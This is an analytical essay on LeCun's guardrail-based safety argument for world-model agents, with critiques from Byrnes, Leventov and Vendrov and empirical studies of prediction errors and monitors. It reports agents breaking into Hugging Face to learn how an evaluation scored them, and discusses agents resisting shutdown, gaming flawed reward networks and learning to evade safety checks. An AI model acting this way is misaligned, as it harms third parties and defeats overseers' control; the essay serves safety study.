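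LeCun has softened his language on this point. In the Korean article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, Park (2026) reports that LeCun said at a discussion in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claims that such models are uncontrollable and intrinsically unsafe, unless he meant that fine-tuning is good enough for today's systems. He also dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

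### Leaky sandboxes

Earlier that month, LeCun discussed several incidents in which AI agents had escaped human control. In one, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as calling the incidents "totally preventable". He blamed poor oversight and sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

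METR's findings support the first part of this explanation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Better isolation could have stopped them. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

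LeCun could reply that the agents had a task and no guardrail against breaking into other people's computers, which is the kind of failure his architecture is meant to prevent. In the interview he emphasised containment instead. Containment is a separate safeguard, and he needs it for his own programme because he proposes to develop guardrails through trial and error in sandboxes, and some of the errors will happen in the real world if the sandboxes fail to contain the agents.

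### The argument in four premises

LeCun has not set out his case as a formal argument, so this reconstruction draws on the paper, the slides and his later statements. If all four premises hold, and the guardrails work as prohibitions or impose a large enough penalty, the agent will not choose a plan that leads to the outcomes the guardrails cover.

1. **Every action comes from minimising the stated cost.** This describes planning in Mode-2, but not the learned policies of Mode-1.
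2. **The guardrail terms cannot be weakened.** LeCun makes the terms immutable, but in the 2022 design the configurator can still lower their weights, or raise the weight of the task until the guardrails no longer affect the choice.
3. **The guardrail terms capture what must be prevented.** Steven Byrnes, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), argues that the design of the intrinsic cost is a hard problem that nobody has solved.
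4. **The system predicts correctly when a plan would violate them.** In his Harvard slides, LeCun himself lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

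## Objections to the safety argument, and the replies

Even if the configurator cannot change the guardrail weights, the safety argument still depends on three assumptions: every action comes from minimising the cost, the guardrails cover what must be prevented, and the agent correctly predicts when a plan would violate them. Critics dispute all three, and LeCun's own description of the agent counts against the first.

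### Actions that skip the costs

In Mode-1, a guardrail can influence an action only through the plans that the policy learned to copy, and copying loses some of the protection. Suppose a kitchen robot's plan stops a knife 2 centimetres from someone's hand, and the policy misses the planned position by 3 centimetres. If training measures the error as a distance, the penalty is the same whether the knife stops 5 centimetres from the hand or hits it. LeCun leaves the choice of measure open, so designers could penalise dangerous errors more heavily. A policy trained on simulated experience can also keep the world model's biases after it stops consulting the model, according to *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). And if engineers correct a faulty guardrail, the policy will behave as before until they retrain it.

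LeCun also lists a way to train a Mode-1 policy without a cost function, by having the agent watch an expert and learn to reproduce what the expert does. This is awkward for his argument, because he calls language models unsafe for merely imitating people.

The best reply is that the agent could also check the guardrail costs before a Mode-1 action. In LeCun's Mode-1, the agent can already optionally predict the next state and its cost, so that it can correct the world model afterwards. It could make this prediction before acting and block the action if the guardrail cost is too high. LeCun doesn't propose this, but it would need no new kind of module.

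Such a check would take much less computation than planning, since the agent would simulate one course of action instead of thousands. But the simulation has to extend far enough ahead. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. A check that simulates only the next tenth of a second covers 2 metres, and may not detect a problem until a crash is unavoidable. A useful check would simulate braking after each proposed action, for about 25 more steps, and confirm that the car could still stop in time. The critic could estimate the later harm instead, but it is a trained network and can be wrong.

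The agent also has only one world model, which may be in use for planning another task while several policies run. The agent would probably need a second, smaller world model reserved for safety checks, and a perception module that includes people and hazards in its estimate of the world's state whatever the task.

A shield is a monitor that intercepts unsafe actions. According to Wang and colleagues, a shield can keep behaviour within bounds wherever it has the authority to intervene, but it doesn't certify the agent's learned model. With a shield, the premise would survive in a weaker form. Every action would have passed a cost check, though some would not minimise the cost. This objection looks the easiest to meet of those raised against LeCun's argument.

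### Writing a cost for human welfare

Byrnes published a detailed case against the guardrails in May 2023. It starts with the other drives that LeCun wants in the intrinsic cost, such as hunger, which for a robot means a low battery. If people might decline to recharge it, the robot can lower its expected cost by charming them, or by getting control of a power supply so that it doesn't need their permission. An agent that avoids pain has a similar reason to limit what people can do to it, and a curious agent has a reason to stop them from keeping it somewhere dull. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the way very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources, stay switched on and prevent changes to its goals.

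Removing these three drives wouldn't be enough. Byrnes thinks that an agent may need curiosity to work at all, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either. Kind treatment often makes people cooperative, but people also have motives such as friendship, and an agent without such motives would cooperate only while cooperating served its goals.

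In an interview that AIPressRoom reposted, LeCun said AI systems won't have the same motivations as humans because "We'll design them not to", and that building in drives is the only way to make them controllable. Byrnes accepts that suitable drives are possible in principle, since most people have them, but objects that nobody knows how to write them down.

LeCun's 2022 paper mentions costs that would make an agent enjoy praise, take pleasure in people's joy and dislike their pain, but has no formula for any of them. Byrnes therefore had to guess how such a cost might work, and invited LeCun to correct him:

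1. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy or pain.
2. A weighted average of the ratings gives each frame a single score.
3. A neural network learns to predict this score for any frame.
4. Engineers freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost, where a high score lowers the energy.

The frozen network then has to score situations unlike anything in its training data, where neural networks are often wrong. The planner makes this worse, because it searches for whatever scores well, including states that score well by mistake. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI finds that films of happy people raise its score. It starts making its own, and discovers that certain odd textures produce extremely high scores. The example becomes alarming when the AI realises that people might want to turn the film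 off, because it then has a reason to stop them.

The critic has a similar problem, since it must estimate the future cost of plans unlike any in the agent's past. Designers could add a penalty for unfamiliar situations, and Byrnes sees some promise in this. But he expects the obvious versions to severely limit the agent's ability to learn new things and do research.

His criticism applies best to guardrails such as empathy and submission. A rule against swinging an arm near people doesn't need a network trained to judge human feelings, though it still relies on perception to detect the people.

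Even a simple cost can fail if its input changes meaning, a problem that Byrnes raised in the comments under his post. The intrinsic cost takes the agent's internal representation as input, and that representation keeps changing as the world model learns. Suppose the first number in the representation is the distance to the nearest person, and a guardrail cost rises when that number falls below 1. After more training, the first number might stand for battery charge and the fifth for the distance. The world model could still predict just as well, because its parts changed together, but the guardrail, which did not change, would now react to a low battery instead of a nearby person.

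One participant in the forum discussion *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* suggested that engineers may have to train the world model and be able to interpret it before they can specify the cost. Roman Leventov, replying to Byrnes in the comments, proposed treating immutability as very slow learning. Engineers would revise the guardrails between versions, and the upper levels of the world model would change slowly enough for the guardrails and people to keep up. He thought those levels might have to stay nearly fixed for five years at a time. Such slow change would be a major drawback because the design's main attraction is how well it should learn.

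In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that LeJEPA, a method for training JEPA models, can recover the variables that describe the world, up to a linear transformation. Let w be the list of those variables. If the representation is z = Aw before retraining and z′ = A′w afterwards, with A′ invertible, then z = A(A′)⁻¹z′. Engineers could in principle reconnect a frozen guardrail by finding the matrix A(A′)⁻¹, without redesigning the guardrail. But the proof covers worlds whose rules of change stay the same over time and whose randomness is added at each step. A home where people react to the robot may not meet those conditions.

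### Monitoring, inspection and repeated engineering

In a longer reply to Byrnes, Leventov also proposed an extra component called the "Altruism Controller". It would learn how much the social terms of the cost usually contribute to a plan, compared with self-serving terms such as power and resources. The normal balance depends on the level of planning. Saving energy can reasonably dominate a robot's plan for opening a kitchen cabinet, but the well-being of the people around it should count for more when it plans a whole day. If a plan for the day were unusually self-serving, the controller would trigger new planning at a higher level or have the configurator set up the actor differently.

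Leventov concedes that this is no "ironclad guarantee". The controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it, although a robot able to do that could also tamper with the immutable cost. The controller can detect a plan in which selfish terms openly outweigh social ones, but not a plan that satisfies a faulty social term, a gap Leventov doesn't discuss. In Byrnes's film example, the network's output indicates that people are very happy, so the plan would look exceptionally altruistic and the controller would let it through.

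Leventov also questions the aim of full obedience. He thinks some tension between social and selfish motives could be useful, because a completely subservient robot would be dangerous in the hands of bad people. This counts against LeCun's later proposal to make submission one of the two main guardrails.

Inspecting the agent's explicit plans, as Vendrov suggests, could catch some of what the controller misses. In the film example, an inspector would only need to see that the plan is to make strange films, whatever its score. In *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov concedes that a powerful agent might learn to predict and avoid the safety checks, but expects the transparent structure to give the defenders a big advantage. Byrnes himself notes that if people could interpret the critic well enough, they could connect the designers' intentions directly to the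 agent's motives, without a perfect intrinsic cost.

The commenters on Vendrov's post were less confident. One pointed out that the world model's state is still a large set of numbers produced by training, like the inside of any other neural network. Another thought interpretation would be extraordinarily hard in LeCun's design, though even harder in others. That seems fair. The design separates the predicted states and their costs from everything else, so inspectors know where to look, but they still have to work out what the predicted states mean.

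LeCun's reply is that he expects safety to come through "a process of iterative refinement", as it did with cars and aeroplanes. In his 2023 MIT slides, quoted in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. On this view, Byrnes is asking for the details of a machine that nobody has built, and engineers will find the faults in each guardrail when they test it.

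Byrnes anticipated this answer. He agrees that a vision paper can leave most details for later, but not the intrinsic cost. If researchers solve everything else, they may end up knowing how to build a powerful AI with callous disregard for people, but not how to build a friendly one. He also points out that the intrinsic cost could take a long time to work out, even with trial and error.

The turbojet comparison works best if there is plenty of time. A jet aircraft first flew in 1939, 19 years after the date LeCun chose, whereas Digital Watch reports that he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years. A planner that minimises a faulty cost may also search for the conditions its testers overlooked, which an engine does not do, so a guardrail can pass many ordinary tests and still fail once the agent becomes better at planning. Repeated engineering could plausibly improve simple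 guardrails on weak robots, where failures are visible and engineers can repair the damage, but it is much less reassuring for an agent that could prevent the repairs.

### When the agent predicts harm incorrectly

A perfect guardrail cost is of little use if the world model predicts the wrong future. In the delivery robot example, with a guardrail weight of 2, plan A goes through the crowded corridor and costs 9, while plan B takes longer and costs 6. Suppose the world model misses someone in the corridor and predicts a guardrail cost of 0.5 for plan A instead of 4. Plan A now costs 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the robot chooses it over plan B. The guardrail weight would have to exceed 10 for the robot to choose plan B. If the predicted guardrail cost were 0, no weight would be high enough, and a hard limit wouldn't block plan A either.

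Small errors may not change the robot's choice. With a predicted guardrail cost of 3, plan A would cost 7 and the robot would still take the longer route. Wang and colleagues call a mistake a "decision-critical error" if it changes a decision relevant to safety, such as which plan ranks as safest. They also warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

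A more thorough search can make an agent less safe. Suppose the agent's world model wrongly predicts no harm for one in every thousand harmful shortcuts. If the agent considers only one harmful shortcut, it will rarely encounter such an error, but if it simulates 9,000, it should find about nine and will prefer them because they seem both quick and harmless.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, may show this effect. The researchers tested several world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. One, TD-MPC2, succeeded only 12% of the time when trained only on recorded data. The researchers suspect that its planner chose actions unlike those in the recordings, which caused the predictor to make errors.

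The JEPA models did much better under familiar conditions, and one, LeWorldModel, succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate robustness test, its baseline success rate was 50.8%, which fell to 6% when the background colour changed and to 22% when the block's colour changed. Maes and colleagues also compared prediction errors in successful and failed plans, using 256 trajectories in each of four increasingly unfamiliar settings. The errors largely overlapped, so a low average error was a poor sign that a plan would work.

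These results are directly relevant to LeCun's design because the agents plan with JEPA world models. But the models are small, the tests included no guardrail costs, and a failed attempt to push a block harms nobody. A guardrail cost would still share the weakness in the task cost's input, because both would depend on the same representations and predictions. A new floor colour might therefore make both costs inaccurate.

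*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about average accuracy, and found that JEPA models both predict and plan much worse where training data are sparse. This is a problem for guardrails, because designers will usually have few recordings of serious accidents. Distance in time also matters. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), which included tests on sixteen simulated robot tasks, found that a world model could guide planning only when the target lay close to the end of the imagined trajectory. That finding concerns reaching goals, so it applies to guardrails only by analogy.

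LeCun has a good partial answer, which is to replan often. If someone steps into view in the corridor, the robot can turn back. Designers could also run several world models and treat disagreement between them as a reason for caution, or limit the agent to short simulations. But replanning doesn't help when a single action does irreversible harm, and models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

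Planners are also improving. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 96.50% on four standard simulated tasks, and 73.83% on a new test in which conditions shift away from the training data. The tests differ too much to compare these results directly with LeWorldModel's 6%, but brittleness in one generation of models clearly need not persist in the next. Even so, the new planner fails about a quarter of the time when conditions shift.

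### Guardrails that already use predictions

Developers have begun to add predictive guardrails to language-model agents. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that worked without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction and then decide for themselves, and agents that had to submit their actions to a predictive check that could block them. The same language model usually ran the agent and made the predictions. The table compares agents without predictions to those with the compulsory check, in office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks.

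| Agent's model | Workflow safety score (0–100) | Workflow completion score (0–100) | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The compulsory check made all four agents safer in the digital workflows, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. It also used 6.31 times as many tokens in the workflows and 3.15 times as many in the household tasks. Optional predictions helped less, and lowered the workflow safety score for two of the four models.

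Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions given to the Qwen agent. Replacing the real explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and cut the completion score by 10.5. Inverting the predictions raised safety to 90.1 and cut completion to 13.7. The agent violated fewer rules largely because it got so little done, so a safety score alone is not enough to judge a guardrail.

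This part of the study does not apply well to LeCun's design. A language model can misread or ignore a prediction, whereas LeCun's planner adds the predicted guardrail cost directly to the total cost. This gives his design an advantage, as long as the guardrail cost keeps enough weight in that total.

In another experiment, more relevant to LeCun's architecture, each proposed action was run in a sandbox first, so the agent received its actual consequences instead of a forecast. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because an action can be harmless in itself and still lead to a violation later. A check on Mode-1 actions that looked only one step ahead would have this weakness, while Mode-2 at least scores a whole sequence of actions.

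The study's findings on missed risks also apply to LeCun's design, though the exact figures come from a different kind of predictor. The models were often accurate overall but missed many of the risky steps, and several became much worse at detecting risks further ahead. If 5 steps in 100 are dangerous, a predictor that labels every step safe is 95% accurate but detects no danger. A world model trained mostly on observations of ordinary life could fail in the same way, because its data would include thousands of people walking safely past a robot for every one who gets hurt.
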